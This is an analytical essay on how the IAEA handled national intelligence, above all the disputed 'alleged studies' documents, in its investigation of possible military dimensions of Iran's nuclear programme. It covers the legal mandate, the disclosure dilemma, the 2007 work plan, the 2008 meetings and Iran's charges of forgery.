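# How the IAEA Used National Intelligence in Its 2011 Report on Iran's Suspected Nuclear Weapons Work

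## What the IAEA checks, and why it depends on information from states

The International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA), based in Vienna, checks whether states keep their nuclear material out of weapons. On 8 November 2011 its Director General, Yukiya Amano, sent the Agency's Board of Governors a report on Iran, *Implementation of the NPT Safeguards Agreement* (2011). Its annex covered "possible military dimensions", the Agency's term for the question of whether Iran's nuclear programme had included work on a bomb. The Agency wrote that its information indicated such work, under a structured programme until the end of 2003, and that some of it may have continued afterwards. Much of that information came from national intelligence. One state had supplied over a thousand pages of documents and more than ten had supplied other material, but the Agency named none of them. Iran had dismissed the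 central documents as forgeries three years earlier. The public could not check the accusation or Iran's denial, because only a small circle of people could examine the originals or learn who had obtained them and how.

### The Agency and its inspections

The Director General heads the Agency's staff, called the Secretariat, who carry out inspections, collect information and write the assessments. The Agency's founding treaty, the 1956 Statute of the IAEA, forbids the staff to take instructions from any government and requires governments not to try to influence them. The Director General nonetheless works under the authority of the Board of Governors, made up of 35 member states, which appoints him for a four-year term with the approval of the full membership.

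Under the Statute, inspectors who find a breach report it to the Director General, who must pass the report to the Board. If the Board finds that a state has failed to comply, it calls on that state to remedy the failure and reports it to all members, the UN Security Council and the General Assembly. Officials assess the evidence, and the governments on the Board decide by simple majority how to respond. Some of those governments may have supplied the evidence. The Statute reserves seats on the Board for the members most advanced in nuclear technology, several of which also run large intelligence services.

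The agreements a state has signed determine what inspectors may examine. The Treaty on the Non-Proliferation of Nuclear Weapons (NPT), in force since 1970, obliges every member without nuclear weapons to conclude a comprehensive safeguards agreement. "Safeguards" are the inspections, accounting and analysis the IAEA uses to make sure that nuclear material does not go into weapons. Under the agreement, the state declares all its nuclear material to the IAEA and lets inspectors verify the declaration. Iran's agreement dates from 1974.

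Much of this is stocktaking, as the 2011 report shows. Iran had declared 15 nuclear facilities, plus nine other locations that were all in hospitals. At a research laboratory in Tehran, inspectors measured a store of natural uranium metal and process waste from old experiments and found 19.8 kg less than the 270.7 kg the operator had declared. They were still investigating the difference when the report came out. Based on environmental samples and other checks, the Agency concluded that the main enrichment plant, at Natanz, had operated as Iran declared. These findings are fairly reassuring on their own, but the same report includes the annex on Iran's suspected weapons work.

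The weakness of stocktaking is that it starts from what a state declares. Iran had begun building the Natanz plant without telling the Agency, and the IAEA dates its own concerns to late 2002, when information about the site appeared in open sources. The Agency had drawn up the Additional Protocol in 1997 to narrow this gap. Under this supplementary agreement, which states may choose to accept, a state reports on much more of its nuclear research and industry and admits inspectors to places beyond its declared facilities. Iran signed one in December 2003 but applied it, voluntarily, only until February 2006. As a result, in 2011 the Secretariat could confirm that Iran's declared nuclear material was where it should be, but could not give credible assurance that Iran had no undeclared material.

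### Weapons work that uses no nuclear material

The evidence in the annex mostly concerns an implosion weapon, in which conventional explosives squeeze a core of fissile material until it can sustain a chain reaction. Detonators set off the explosives, and an explosive initiation system spreads the detonation so that pressure reaches the core from all sides at once. A neutron initiator supplies the neutrons that start the chain reaction. A test chamber is a strong vessel in which experimenters can fire explosives and contain the blast, and is not part of the weapon.

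Only the core of a nuclear weapon has to contain fissile material. A team can write computer models, develop detonators, fire test charges and redesign the nose of a missile without taking any material from a declared stockpile. This work of turning fissile material into a usable explosive is called weaponization, and an inspector who measures all the uranium in the country may see no sign of it. It leaves other evidence, such as purchase orders, travel records, letters between offices, oddly shaped buildings and people who know about the work. The Agency can find some of this evidence itself in commercial satellite images or published papers, but a state that intercepts communications and recruits informants will usually find more.

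Whether the Agency should look for such work at all is disputed. The standard safeguards agreement provides for checks on nuclear material "for the exclusive purpose of verifying that such material is not diverted" to weapons. Critics, including the international lawyer Daniel Joyner, read this literally. They argue that research on detonators may well violate the NPT's ban on making nuclear weapons, but that it falls outside the IAEA's remit if no nuclear material is involved, because the treaty puts the Agency in charge of policing safeguards but doesn't appoint anyone to police the ban.

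The IAEA relies on a wider reading of the same article. It says the Board has confirmed many times, from as early as 1992, that the agreement both authorises and requires the agency to check that declared material has stayed in its declared use (correctness) and that the state has no undeclared nuclear activities (completeness). The Secretariat adds that it looks for indicators of nuclear-related activity, including weaponization, in every state with a comprehensive agreement.

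The two sides disagree about what "nuclear activities" means. If it means activities with nuclear material, the Board's reading does not by itself cover a laboratory that detonates explosives and has never held uranium. The best argument for the Agency's position is that a state designing a bomb will eventually need nuclear material for it, so signs of design work are a reason to suspect hidden material, which is plainly the Agency's concern. That seems to me a sound argument for asking questions, but a weaker one for treating the design work itself as a breach of the safeguards agreement.

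In Iran's case the Agency had a second legal basis. Security Council resolution 1929 of 2010, which was mandatory, reaffirmed that Iran had to cooperate on the possible military dimensions of its nuclear program and give the Agency access to the sites, equipment, persons and documents it requested. The critics' objection is therefore weaker against the Agency's work on Iran than against its general practice, and a state under no such resolution could make it more strongly.

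The right to receive intelligence is less contested, though the IAEA Statute gives it little explicit support. Under Article VIII.A, each member "should make available" whatever information it thinks would help the Agency. This leaves members to choose what to send, whereas the next paragraph uses "shall" for scientific results from Agency-assisted projects. The article does not set a standard of proof or require members to explain where their information came from.

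Article VIII of the IAEA Statute seems to have been written with scientific exchange in mind, since it also requires the Agency to assemble the information it receives and make it available in accessible form. If the Agency applied this literally to intelligence reports, states would immediately stop supplying them. Article VII, however, forbids staff to disclose confidential information they learn through their duties. In practice, the Secretariat has kept the raw intelligence confidential and published its conclusions.

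### Iraq, North Korea and Niger

Before 1991 the Agency had little occasion to test these provisions. Iraq belonged to the NPT and was, according to the Washington Institute, a policy research centre, "outwardly in full compliance" with its safeguards obligations. After the Gulf War the Security Council gave the IAEA exceptional powers to search the country. With help from American intelligence, its inspectors uncovered a large secret enrichment effort and papers on weapon design. Some of the work had taken place at Tuwaitha, a site that IAEA inspectors had been visiting for years. They had checked the material Iraq declared there, which was all that routine inspections required.

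The discovery changed how the Agency understood its job. Mark Hibbs, in an article for the Carnegie Endowment (2012), describes a long shift from routine inspection of declared activities towards the search for clandestine ones, under labels such as "information-driven safeguards". He adds that many member states were not kept informed while the Agency's technical experts reworked the system. This helps explain why some governments later objected to a practice that was by then about twenty years old.

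The next case was North Korea, which had told the Agency that it had separated a small amount of plutonium on one occasion. The Agency's analysis of samples suggested that it had done so several times. American satellite photographs then showed two places at the Yongbyon nuclear complex that looked like stores for waste from this work. In February 1993 Hans Blix, then Director General, had the photographs shown to the Board in a closed session, and the Board called on North Korea to admit a special inspection. North Korea refused and in March announced that it would leave the NPT.

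The photographs carried weight partly because they offered an explanation for a discrepancy the Agency had found with its own instruments. Still, Blix was not enthusiastic about using intelligence from states. Twenty years later he warned that the IAEA "must not be the prolonged arm of intelligence agencies", a remark quoted in Arms Control Law's *More Gold from Blix on the IAEA’s use of Information* (2013).

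Information from states can also be false. In the months before the 2003 invasion of Iraq, the American and British governments said that Iraq had sought uranium in Africa. Washington gave the IAEA copies of letters that purported to record a sale of uranium by Niger to Iraq. The Agency's experts compared their form, contents and signatures with genuine correspondence from Niger's government. One letter, dated 2000, bore the name of a foreign minister who had left office in 1989. On 7 March 2003 Mohamed ElBaradei, Blix's successor, told the Security Council that the documents were not authentic.

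The Secretariat had shown that it could publicly reject a powerful member's evidence, even at a very awkward moment. But the case was easy because the forgeries were crude, the Agency had copies to examine, and Niger's government could provide real letters for comparison. A careful forgery, or a file that the supplier would not let the Agency show to the accused, would have been much harder to expose.

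### The disclosure dilemma

States that hold evidence of a violation often keep it to themselves, even when they want the violator punished. The political scientists Allison Carnegie and Austin Carson call this the "disclosure dilemma" in *Secrets in Global Governance* (2020). A government that exposes a rival's violation can hope for penalties on the rival, or at least closer scrutiny of it, which they call the incrimination benefit. But the evidence may also reveal how the government got it. The rival can then move a site underground or change its telephones, and an informant may go to prison or die. They call this the adaptation cost. The dilemma arises only when both are present, because a government with nothing to gain stays silent and one with nothing to lose publishes.

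In a 2018 draft of the book's theory chapter, Carnegie and Carson write that in 1978 the United States had clear indications that Pakistan had misled it about a secret nuclear weapons programme. American officials recognised that publicity would help them rally other countries against Pakistan, but they withheld what they knew. They had reason to fear the consequences of disclosure, because after Washington published photographs of Soviet missiles in Cuba in 1962, the head of the CIA circulated an assessment which concluded that the disclosures had impaired American intelligence collection.

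A government might publish its conclusion but leave out the source, which intelligence officers call scrubbing. Carnegie and Carson argue that this often removes the details an investigator needs to follow up the claim. They also argue that an audience without those details has good reason to suspect manipulation, because the government making the claim usually has a stake in the outcome. Sharing the full evidence only with close allies does not solve the problem either, because the audience at the IAEA is the Board. In their example, the United States might trust Britain and Australia with raw intelligence but still need the votes of Ghana and Estonia.

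Carnegie and Carson's remedy is an international body that takes in sensitive material and restricts access to a few vetted staff, who test it against other sources. The body then publishes its findings without the details that would betray the source. For this to work, states must believe that the body can keep a secret and that its experts judge on technical grounds. Carnegie and Carson note that a record of rejecting bad information helps with the second of these, and the IAEA added to its record by rejecting the Niger letters. Secrecy does not have to be perfect. One official they interviewed, at an unnamed organisation, said that its members expected a few states to break into some of its systems but continued to use them.

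Carnegie and Carson (2020) test this in *Nuclear Proliferation*, the book's chapter on the IAEA, using new data on intelligence disclosures to the Agency and an analysis of all known cases of nuclear proliferation. They report that when the Agency strengthened its protection of intelligence, states shared more with it and the number of suspected nuclear facilities fell. The finding fits the theory, but the test compares the years before and after a reform that came as the Cold War ended. Carnegie and Carson argue that the end of the Cold War made the reform politically possible. It may also have made states more willing to share intelligence and less inclined to build bombs, regardless of how well the Agency protected what it received. Carnegie and Carson discuss this rival explanation in the book, but it is hard to rule out with only one agency and one turning point. The result for sharing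 seems safer than the result for facilities, which depends on more causal steps.

James Acton (2014) reaches a similar practical view for different reasons. In *International Verification and Intelligence*, he argues that arms control verification cannot do without intelligence sharing, though it carries risks for both the services that give the intelligence and the organisation that receives it.

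Keeping intelligence confidential protects the state that supplied it but creates risks for the IAEA. The accused state cannot fully examine the evidence against it, and most of the Board has to take the Secretariat's word that the evidence is sound. Governments also choose what to share, and Carnegie and Carson expect them to send material about their rivals and withhold material about themselves and their friends. Even if every document the IAEA received were genuine, the choice of which countries come under suspicion would still reflect the interests of the states with the best intelligence services. The Secretariat can do little to correct for this, since it does not usually know what a government has withheld.

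## The documents reach the IAEA and are shown to Iran, 2004–2008

The largest body of intelligence on Iran's suspected weapons work came to the IAEA from a government that wanted to keep control of it. The Agency calls this material the alleged studies documentation and has known of it since 2005. It runs to a thousand or so pages and includes letters, reports, presentation slides and engineering drawings. Iran saw a few of the papers in January 2006 but none of the rest until 2008, when it could not take copies away.

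### The laptop

Newspapers traced the documents to a laptop computer smuggled out of Iran, but they gave several different accounts of how. In November 2004 the Washington Post reported, in a passage that Daily Kos quotes, that a "walk-in" (someone who approaches an intelligence service unasked) had brought American intelligence more than 1,000 pages that month. The CIA was unsure whether the pages were authentic or how the informant had got them.

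A year later, William Broad and David Sanger (2005) gave a different account in the New York Times article *Relying on Computer, U.S. Seeks to Prove Iran's Nuclear Aims*. American officials told them that the computer had come in mid-2004 from a longtime contact in Iran, who had received it from a second person who was believed dead. The Washington Times (2005) also wrote of an Iranian source in 2004, and added that some of the papers might not be authentic.

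Germany began to appear in press accounts of the laptop in 2006. According to Arms Control Wonk's *Iranian Nuclear Test Shaft* (2006), the Washington Post now reported that German intelligence had found the material on a laptop stolen by an Iranian citizen. Diplomats in Vienna told the Mail & Guardian that German agents had received the computer in Tehran. According to a press account quoted in Emptywheel's *Googling Laptops of Death* (2006), the laptop had belonged to an Iranian whom German intelligence had tried and failed to recruit, and another Iranian had offered it to foreign intelligence officials in Turkey. According to Sanger's *Nuclear Agency Says Iran Has Used New Technology* (2008), an Iranian technician slipped the laptop out of the country and it reached German and American agencies.

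Almost all of this rests on unnamed officials. The accounts agree that the material came out of Iran through an Iranian and that Western agencies had it by the end of 2004, but they differ on who that person was, where the handover took place and which service was there. Reporters may have garbled a single story, or officials may have blurred it on purpose to protect a source. The journalist Gareth Porter later rejected every version and argues that Israel fabricated the documents. The IAEA's reports don't settle the matter, since they describe the material without mentioning a laptop. It is established only that at least one state had the documents and let the Agency see them in 2005.

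### The American briefings

On 18 July 2005 American officials met Mohamed ElBaradei, then Director General, and his senior colleagues on the top floor of the US mission in Vienna. Robert Joseph, the under secretary of state for arms control, led the session. Broad and Sanger report that the Americans projected some of the pages on a screen and spread others over a conference table. Most were computer simulations and studies, with few signs of laboratory work. The officials were fairly careful in their claims. One of them called the data strongly suggestive but "not definitive", according to a Reuters summary carried by the NZ Herald.

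The first press reports overstated what was in the files. David Albright, a physicist who heads the Institute for Science and International Security, a research group in Washington, complained to the New York Times that it had repeatedly referred to a nuclear warhead design. He wrote that the files described a re-entry vehicle, the part of a missile that carries its payload back down through the atmosphere. They showed a "black box" inside the vehicle and did not contain the word "nuclear". The idea that the box was a nuclear warhead was an inference, though perhaps a good one.

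According to Broad and Sanger, Joseph and his colleagues then gave a shortened version of the briefing to other governments, including those of Argentina, Nigeria, Sri Lanka and Tunisia, and to Ghana's president. For governments that Washington trusted less, American laboratories wrote a 43-page unclassified paper that left out the warhead documents. The United States faced the disclosure dilemma because it wanted votes against Iran on the Board of Governors, and several of those votes belonged to countries with which it did not normally share raw intelligence. On 24 September 2005 the Board passed a resolution critical of Iran by 22 votes to 1, with 12 abstentions. It is hard to know how much the briefings contributed, because the resolution rested on Iran's record of concealment, which the Agency had documented for itself.

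Washington had refused to declassify the material, so IAEA inspectors could not show it to Iran and ask for a detailed explanation. ElBaradei told the New York Times that due process required him to establish whether intelligence was authentic and to share it with the country concerned, and that neither had happened. Sanger reports that the Agency had been asking since 2005 for permission to show Iran the evidence.

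His staff seem to have been divided about it. European diplomats told Broad and Sanger that the Agency's nuclear analysts found the documents credible. But in February 2007, the Los Angeles Times' *U.N. Calls U.S. Data on Iran’s Nuclear Aims Unreliable* reported strong doubts among officials in Vienna. One who had been briefed was "very unconvinced". A senior diplomat at the Agency said that nearly all the intelligence it had received on Iran since 2002 had proved wrong.

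One of their reasons was that most of the papers were in English, a point that Arms Control Wonk's *Is the Laptop of Death Bogus?* (2007) took up at once. But Broad and Sanger had described the warhead documents as written in Persian, and most of the documents that the IAEA listed in 2008 were also in Persian. The officials may have seen translations or slides made for the briefing, though no source confirms this. The 2008 list still makes the objection about language look weak.

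### Green salt, explosives and a missile

The studies seem to have first appeared in the Agency's own papers in the IAEA's *Developments in the Implementation of the NPT Safeguards Agreement* (2006), a brief of 31 January 2006 by Olli Heinonen, the head of safeguards. He wrote that on 5 December 2005 the Agency had "reiterated" its request for a meeting with Iran on the subject, so it must have raised the matter earlier.

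Heinonen's brief divides the material into three strands, which the Agency kept in all its later reports. The first, the Green Salt Project, concerned converting uranium dioxide into uranium tetrafluoride. This compound, called green salt for its colour, can be made into either the gas used in enrichment or uranium metal. The second was a set of high-explosives tests, and the third was the design of a missile re-entry vehicle.

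The Agency was worried that the three strands "appear to have administrative interconnections", as Heinonen put it. Each strand has an innocent explanation on its own. Countries with civilian nuclear programmes make green salt, armies test explosives, and a missile can carry a conventional payload. These explanations become much harder to believe if the same organisation was running all three.

Iran agreed to discuss only the green salt. At a meeting on 27 January 2006, the Agency showed Iranian officials a flow diagram for small-scale conversion and some communications about the project. Iran answered that its Atomic Energy Organization ran all national nuclear projects and that the allegations were baseless. When Heinonen returned on 26 February, Iranian officials also argued that developing a second conversion method at home would have made no sense, because they had already bought the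 technology for a large conversion plant at Esfahan.

The IAEA Director General's report of the next day, *Implementation of the NPT Safeguards Agreement in the Islamic Republic of Iran* (2006), recorded this argument and a fact that weighs against it. Iran had earlier said that the company named in the documents handled procurement for the Esfahan plant and designed and built a uranium ore plant at Gchine. Iran could therefore hardly claim that the name was invented, although a forger could also have learned of the company's nuclear work.

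In January Heinonen wrote that all three strands "could have a military nuclear dimension". The equivalent sentence in the February report said they "could involve nuclear material", although the older phrase appears two paragraphs later. The wording may have changed for legal reasons. Later in the February report the Agency conceded that it had only limited authority to investigate possible weapons work "absent some nexus to nuclear material", and that it was asking for Iran's cooperation as a matter of transparency.

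The dispute over the IAEA's remit, described earlier, made the green salt more important than its share of the files suggests. Only two pages of the laptop material dealt with it, according to the Los Angeles Times. But it was the only part that plainly involved uranium. A document tying it to the missile work would link that work to nuclear material and give the Agency much firmer ground for asking about missiles.

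### The work plan of August 2007

Iran remained reluctant to discuss the studies fully until 21 August 2007, when it agreed with the Agency on a timetable for settling the open questions about its nuclear past. The IAEA (2007) circulated the text six days later as INFCIRC/711, and diplomats called it the work plan. The Agency was to send all its remaining questions by 15 September, and Iran was to answer them in stages.

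The plan covered the alleged studies in a separate part, with weaker terms than the rest of the plan. Iran first stated that it considered the allegations politically motivated and baseless. The Agency then undertook to give Iran "access to the documentation it has in its possession" on the three strands. Iran would review the material and inform the Agency of its assessment "upon receiving all related documents".

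Those two phrases conflict. A person can have access to a document by reading it on a screen, but "receiving" it suggests taking it away. The Agency also offered only the documents it possessed, while Iran would give its assessment only after receiving all the related documents, some of which might have been in Washington. Even the documents the Agency had promised to show belonged, in effect, to someone else. The negotiators may have left the wording inconsistent because neither side would have signed a clearer text.

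Iran believed that it had kept its side of the plan and that the Agency had not. Iran's ambassador to the IAEA, Ali Asghar Soltanieh, made this argument to the Board on 5 June 2008, in a speech published by Iran Watch as *U.S. Ignores Outcome of IAEA Technical Examination of its Allegations* (2008). He said the plan required the Agency to deliver the documents and Iran to give its assessment, after which the matter would be closed. He added that the plan did not provide for meetings or interviews, and that Iran had agreed to discussions out of goodwill.

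The Secretariat expected much more. ElBaradei complained that Iran had not given the Agency access to all the documents and people it had asked for, or the substantive explanations needed to support its denials. Soltanieh had the stronger argument on the text of the plan alone, which required Iran only to provide an assessment. But Iran had other obligations. The Security Council had directed the Agency to clarify the issue, and a timetable agreed between Iran and the Agency could not cancel that directive.

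A week after the agreement, Albright and Shire (2007), in *A Flawed IAEA-Iran Agreement on Resolving Outstanding Issues*, objected that it gave inspectors no right of access to the people, sites and records they would need to check Iran's answers. They also disliked the plan's references to closing files and a clause stating that there were "no other remaining issues" about Iran's past programme. If significant new evidence turned up later, Iran could say that the file was closed. Soltanieh came close to saying this in 2008, when he accused the United States of producing new documents just as the Agency was preparing its spring report, in order "to open an endless process".

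### The meetings of April and May 2008

Arms Control Wonk (2008) dates the American release of the laptop evidence to the IAEA to 14 February 2008. The Agency's leaders had already seen the evidence in 2005, so the release presumably let them use it more widely. The New York Sun's *U.S. Shares Iran Intelligence With U.N. Nuclear Watchdog* describes Washington declassifying particular items and passing them on. In February 2008, Iran declined to look at some of the material, and Heinonen briefed the members of the Board on it, including an analysis of what the missile's payload might be.

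Iran changed its position in the spring, agreeing in Tehran on 21 and 22 April to address the studies, as well as the purchases and research of several institutes linked to the military. The Agency's team returned for meetings on 28–30 April and 13–14 May and presented information on all three subjects, including material that Iran had refused to review in February. The Agency also sent Iran a further list of written questions on 9 May. Iran replied on 23 May, three days before the Director General's report went to the Board, so the IAEA (2008) could say only that it was still assessing the reply.

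An annex to that report lists 18 documents that the Agency had shown to Iran. They are a mixed collection:

- an 11-page report in Farsi, dated January–February 2004, on tests of detonators;
- a single undated page in Farsi, with a diagram of an arrangement for an underground test;
- a five-page paper in English about an experiment with an explosive initiation system;
- a one-page letter in Farsi, dated 3 March 2003, to the management of the Shahid Hemat Industrial Group, a missile manufacturer.

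The letter bears the name of M. Fakhrizadeh, whom the 2011 annex places in charge of the suspected programme. It refers to the "Amad Plan", the name used in the intelligence for the whole programme, and contains a request for help with the prompt transfer of data for "Project 111", the part that dealt with the missile. If the letter is genuine, it is important because it is ordinary office correspondence that connects a named official to a named factory. The detonator report contains far more engineering, but its purpose is more open to dispute.

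The Agency held much of the information only in electronic form and, as it told the Board, "was not authorized to provide copies to Iran". According to Soltanieh's speech, Iranian experts watched the pages as a slide presentation and took notes over three days. They asked for at least a list of the documents, which Heinonen gave them, and then for copies to study before the next round. Soltanieh said they were told that the United States had not given permission. He counted 86 pages in all. If that figure is right, Iran saw less than a tenth of the documentation.

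Iran dismissed the documents as forgeries, and its written answers came to more than 200 pages, again by his count. He argued that a state which accuses another should not be able to dictate how and when the Secretariat uses the evidence.

The Agency's own conduct supports his point about the copies. In 2005 Iran had shown inspectors a 15-page document on casting uranium metal into hemispheres, a step related to making weapon components, which it said had come unrequested from a foreign supply network. It let them read the document again in January 2006 and place it under seal, but refused them a copy. The Agency kept asking for one "to complete its assessment", and Iran eventually handed it over under the work plan. By the same reasoning, Iran's experts could reasonably say that they could not assess 86 pages just by reading them under supervision.

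Still, Iran had seen the names, dates and offices in the letters, so even without copies it could have opened its own files or made the officials concerned available.

### The missing link between the uranium and the missile

The restriction did the most harm to the most important evidence. The Agency believed that administrative ties connected the green salt work, which the intelligence lists as Project 5, with the missile work of Project 111. Iran replied that it could not assess documents it had not seen, and the Agency had to admit that this was fair. Its staff had seen the documents behind this conclusion but did not possess them, so they could not show them to Iran. Soltanieh nevertheless told the Board that Heinonen himself had said Iran had been shown everything. Heinonen may have meant everything the Agency held, which would fit the promise in the work plan.

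So the Secretariat told the Board that there was a connection, relying on papers it could not produce, reread or send to a laboratory. The Board had to trust the Secretariat's memory and notes as well as its judgement.

On 2 June, a week after the report, ElBaradei told the Board it was unfortunate that the Agency could not provide copies (ElBaradei, 2008, *Introductory Statement by Director General Mohamed ElBaradei to the IAEA Board*). He asked for the release of documents that were "not sensitive from the proliferation perspective", and specifically mentioned those on the links between the three strands.

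The request was well chosen. A government has an obvious reason to withhold a drawing that could help someone build a weapon, but a letter between two offices carries no such risk. The remaining reason to withhold the letter is to protect whoever supplied it. That can be a serious reason, because only a few people may have handled the letter, and Iran could work out who they were.

In the same speech, ElBaradei said that, apart from the uranium metal document, the Agency had no information that Iran had actually designed or manufactured nuclear material components or other key parts of a weapon. The Agency also had not seen signs that anyone had used nuclear material in the alleged studies. In September, the IAEA (2008) reported that questions about the studies were still outstanding.

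The link reappears in the 2011 annex, where the Agency wrote that it had since been shown documents that established a connection between Project 5 and Project 111, and therefore between nuclear material and the development of a new missile payload. This statement is firmer than the one from 2008, but the Agency still used the word "shown", which leaves unclear whether it was ever allowed to keep the documents or present them to Iran.

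### One supplier or several

The two reports also differ on who supplied the evidence. In May 2008, the Agency attributed the information it had presented in Tehran to "several Member States" and said it appeared to come from multiple sources over different periods. In the 2011 annex, it attributed the alleged studies documentation to "a Member State".

The change in wording may not be a retreat. The 2008 phrase covers everything the Agency had presented on the three subjects, which may have included papers from outside the main collection, while the 2011 phrase refers only to that collection. Soltanieh told the Board that the United States had provided every document but one. That would loosely fit both phrases, though two states would not usually be called "several", and he did not explain how he knew.

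The number of suppliers also does not show how many separate sources there were, because allied services exchange files, and three governments can hand over material that began with the same informant. When the Washington Post reported in March 2008 that the intelligence agencies of several countries had given the IAEA corroborating evidence, Arms Control Wonk attached an "echo chamber warning" to the claim. The newspaper's example of new evidence, a detail from the missile papers, had been in the press since March 2005, and the Americans had already briefed the IAEA on it. Neither the 2008 report nor the 2011 annex gives enough detail about the suppliers for an outsider to rule out a shared source.

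## Whether the documents were genuine: Iran's charges and the IAEA's answers

Nobody outside a few governments could trace the documents to their source, so the dispute over whether they were genuine focused on the documents themselves. Iran always called them forgeries. It set out its case in a 117-page presentation given to the IAEA on 14 May 2008, then repeated and extended it in notes to the Agency until late 2014. Some of its arguments address whether the documents were forged, but others show only that Iran had no fair chance to respond, and would hold even if every document were genuine.

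### What Iran accepted

In a report of 15 September 2008, the IAEA wrote that Iran's reply had concentrated on "deficiencies in form and format" and that Iran had confirmed some of the information in the documents. ElBaradei told the Board a week later that the confirmed information included the names of people and organisations. The Agency held that it had to take the documents seriously because they were comprehensive and detailed, and because Iran accepted that they were partly accurate.

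Iran answered in a note of 28 September, which appeared in Russian as the IAEA's *Сообщение от 28 сентября 2008 года* (2008). It argued that anyone forging a document will use real names to make it convincing. That is true, so a correct name is weak evidence that a document is genuine unless a forger would have had trouble finding the name. A senior IAEA official told Porter, on condition of anonymity, that the names of people in the relevant Iranian bodies were easy to obtain, according to Porter's article republished by the news site Common Dreams (2009). A detail that outsiders were unlikely to know would be stronger evidence. In August 2008 the Agency asked to visit three civilian workshops that appeared in the documents, but it could not begin this check until 2015.

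In the same note, Iran denied that it had confirmed anything and listed the Agency's statements that it had as misquotations. Perhaps Iranian officials had agreed only that certain people and companies existed, and the Agency had counted this as confirmation. Iran could have cleared this up by marking which parts of the documents were correct and which were invented, as the Agency had proposed in August. ElBaradei repeated the request in public, according to AFP's *IAEA urges Iran to come clean on alleged nuke warhead studies* (2008). Iran worried that settling some of the questions would expose secrets about its conventional forces and missiles, and the Agency offered to discuss ways of protecting those secrets.

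According to the Agency's 2011 annex, Iranian officials also agreed, in Tehran in May 2008, that the information about the missile's payload would, if true, amount to a nuclear weapons programme. The Agency had not mentioned this in its September 2008 report. The concession has no bearing on whether the papers were genuine, but it made it harder for Iran to argue later that they described an ordinary warhead. Nevertheless, *Amano's New Report Repetition of Unfounded Claims* (2011), from the state news agency IRNA, argued that the evidence, even if true, could relate to conventional military work.

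### Marks, seals and formats

Iran objected that the Agency held much of the material only as electronic files, which are easy to alter. A forgery was therefore possible, but genuine records copied from an office computer would be just as easy to alter. Iran also complained that the documents were incomplete and varied in structure. A programme with several offices and contractors would probably produce papers in several formats, so the variety is weak evidence either way.

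Soltanieh, Iran's ambassador, told Porter that none of the supposedly top secret papers had a security classification, and that letters from defence ministry officials lacked government seals. In another of Porter's articles on Common Dreams, an anonymous IAEA official confirmed that the classifications were missing but said this was "not a killer argument", because the governments that supplied the papers might have removed them. Porter objected that an intelligence service was unlikely to remove marks that helped prove a document authentic.

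Porter later reported that some governments and companies put small differences into each copy of a secret document so they can tell which copy leaked. An intelligence service that wants to protect its source will therefore strip the markings before passing a document on, and may retype or even rewrite the text.

Heinonen gave Porter a different explanation, that a document taken straight from the computer it was typed on would have no classification yet. Porter finds it implausible that one agent could have reached so many documents at that stage, but Heinonen's explanation only has to cover some of them.

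The Agency's apparent failure to ask about the originals is harder to excuse. The anonymous official said that the Agency did not know whether the original letters had been marked confidential, and Heinonen declined to tell Porter whether he had asked to inspect them. In the Niger case, the Agency had compared the letters with genuine ones. The lack of any such check here shows only that the Agency had not found out whether the Iranian originals were marked, though Porter takes it as a sign that they were not.

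The Agency did examine the form of documents that came from Iran. According to Iran's note of September 2008, Agency staff at a meeting that August questioned a fold on the copied first page of an Iranian document about green salt and differences between its typefaces, and they asked for originals. Iran asked why it should not have the same right, and it is hard to see a good answer.

Iran's side was not consistent either. IRNA argued in 2011 that Farsi texts, seals, signatures and official headers would not prove that a document came from the Iranian state, presumably because anyone could fake them. If so, a careful forger would have added seals, and their absence is weak evidence of forgery.

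By late 2014 Iran was making a more specific charge, according to a Reuters report carried in *Iran says docs on suspected nuclear bomb research ‘forged’* (2014). It told the Agency that the documents contained "fake names with specific pronunciations" that pointed to one IAEA member as the forger. This is hard to reconcile with Iran's earlier argument that a forger would use real names, though a forger could use both real and fake ones. An invented official would be much better evidence of forgery than a missing stamp, because the Agency could look for him in other records. Iran said it had presented evidence of fabrication at meetings that October and November, but the Reuters report gives no example of a false name.

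### Size, errors and a document in English

The Agency gave its main reply to the forgery charge in the 2011 annex. It judged forgery unlikely because the documentation was so extensive and the work described in it so comprehensive and complex. This is a good argument against the sort of forger who produced the Niger letters, but a weaker one against a state with its own missile engineers and weapons scientists, which could write a thousand pages if it thought the result justified the effort.

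A large collection is riskier to forge because it gives the accused more chances to catch a mistake. But Iran had seen only a small part of this collection, so the people best placed to find mistakes never checked most of it.

Iranian officials pointed out technical flaws in one document they were shown, a diagram of the uranium process, and Heinonen acknowledged "technical inconsistencies" in it when he briefed member states in February 2008. The Washington Post had reported in 2006 that Sandia National Laboratories, an American weapons laboratory, ran computer simulations of the missile plans and concluded that none of them would have worked. Errors like these are about as likely in the early work of a real project as in a forgery.

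An anonymous senior IAEA official told Porter that Sandia had also doubted whether the papers were genuine, but this claim is uncertain. The month before, Porter had quoted an official, possibly the same one, who remembered the Post's reporter, Dafna Linzer, writing that three laboratories had examined the documents and two had found them credible. Linzer told Porter that she had never reported tests by two other laboratories.

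Iran complained that nothing tied the documents to it, and this complaint was strongest for document 18, which was about an experiment with an explosive initiation system. The Agency listed it as five pages in English, but Iran said it was three pages of diagrams with a few English words and no Persian. It was also the only document that Iran did not attribute to the United States.

Document 18 was valuable to the Agency because it had a separate origin. In September 2008 the IAEA reported that some important parameters in the missile papers matched those in document 18 and in the material on detonators. Such a match is unlikely to arise by chance, so it is strong evidence that the documents were genuine if the two suppliers obtained their papers independently, but it is worthless as evidence if whoever wrote document 18 had seen the American collection.

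There is some reason to doubt that the two sets of papers were independent. Porter's 2014 IPS article *History of Key Document in IAEA Probe Suggests Israeli Forgery* quotes a 2008 interview in which Albright said Heinonen had told him that a document obtained earlier that year confirmed his trust in the older collection, and that it had "probably" come from Israel. Israel and the United States both wanted pressure on Iran and could exchange files. The Agency has published nothing to show whether the two sets were independent.

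In the IAEA's *Communications dated 18 March 2013 received from the Permanent Mission* (2013), Iran wrote that the Agency had claimed in 2008 that document 18 belonged to Iran, but in the 2011 annex claimed only that Iran had had access to it. Iran could have had access to a document that another country wrote. Iran said that when it asked about the change, the Agency replied only that a country had told it so.

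### Complaints that concern fairness

Iran often treated the withholding of evidence as proof that the evidence was false. In a 2009 letter to ElBaradei, Soltanieh wrote that Washington had not handed over original documents because it had no authentic ones, according to International Business Times' *Iran dismisses bomb studies intelligence as forged*. But a government might also withhold genuine documents to protect a source.

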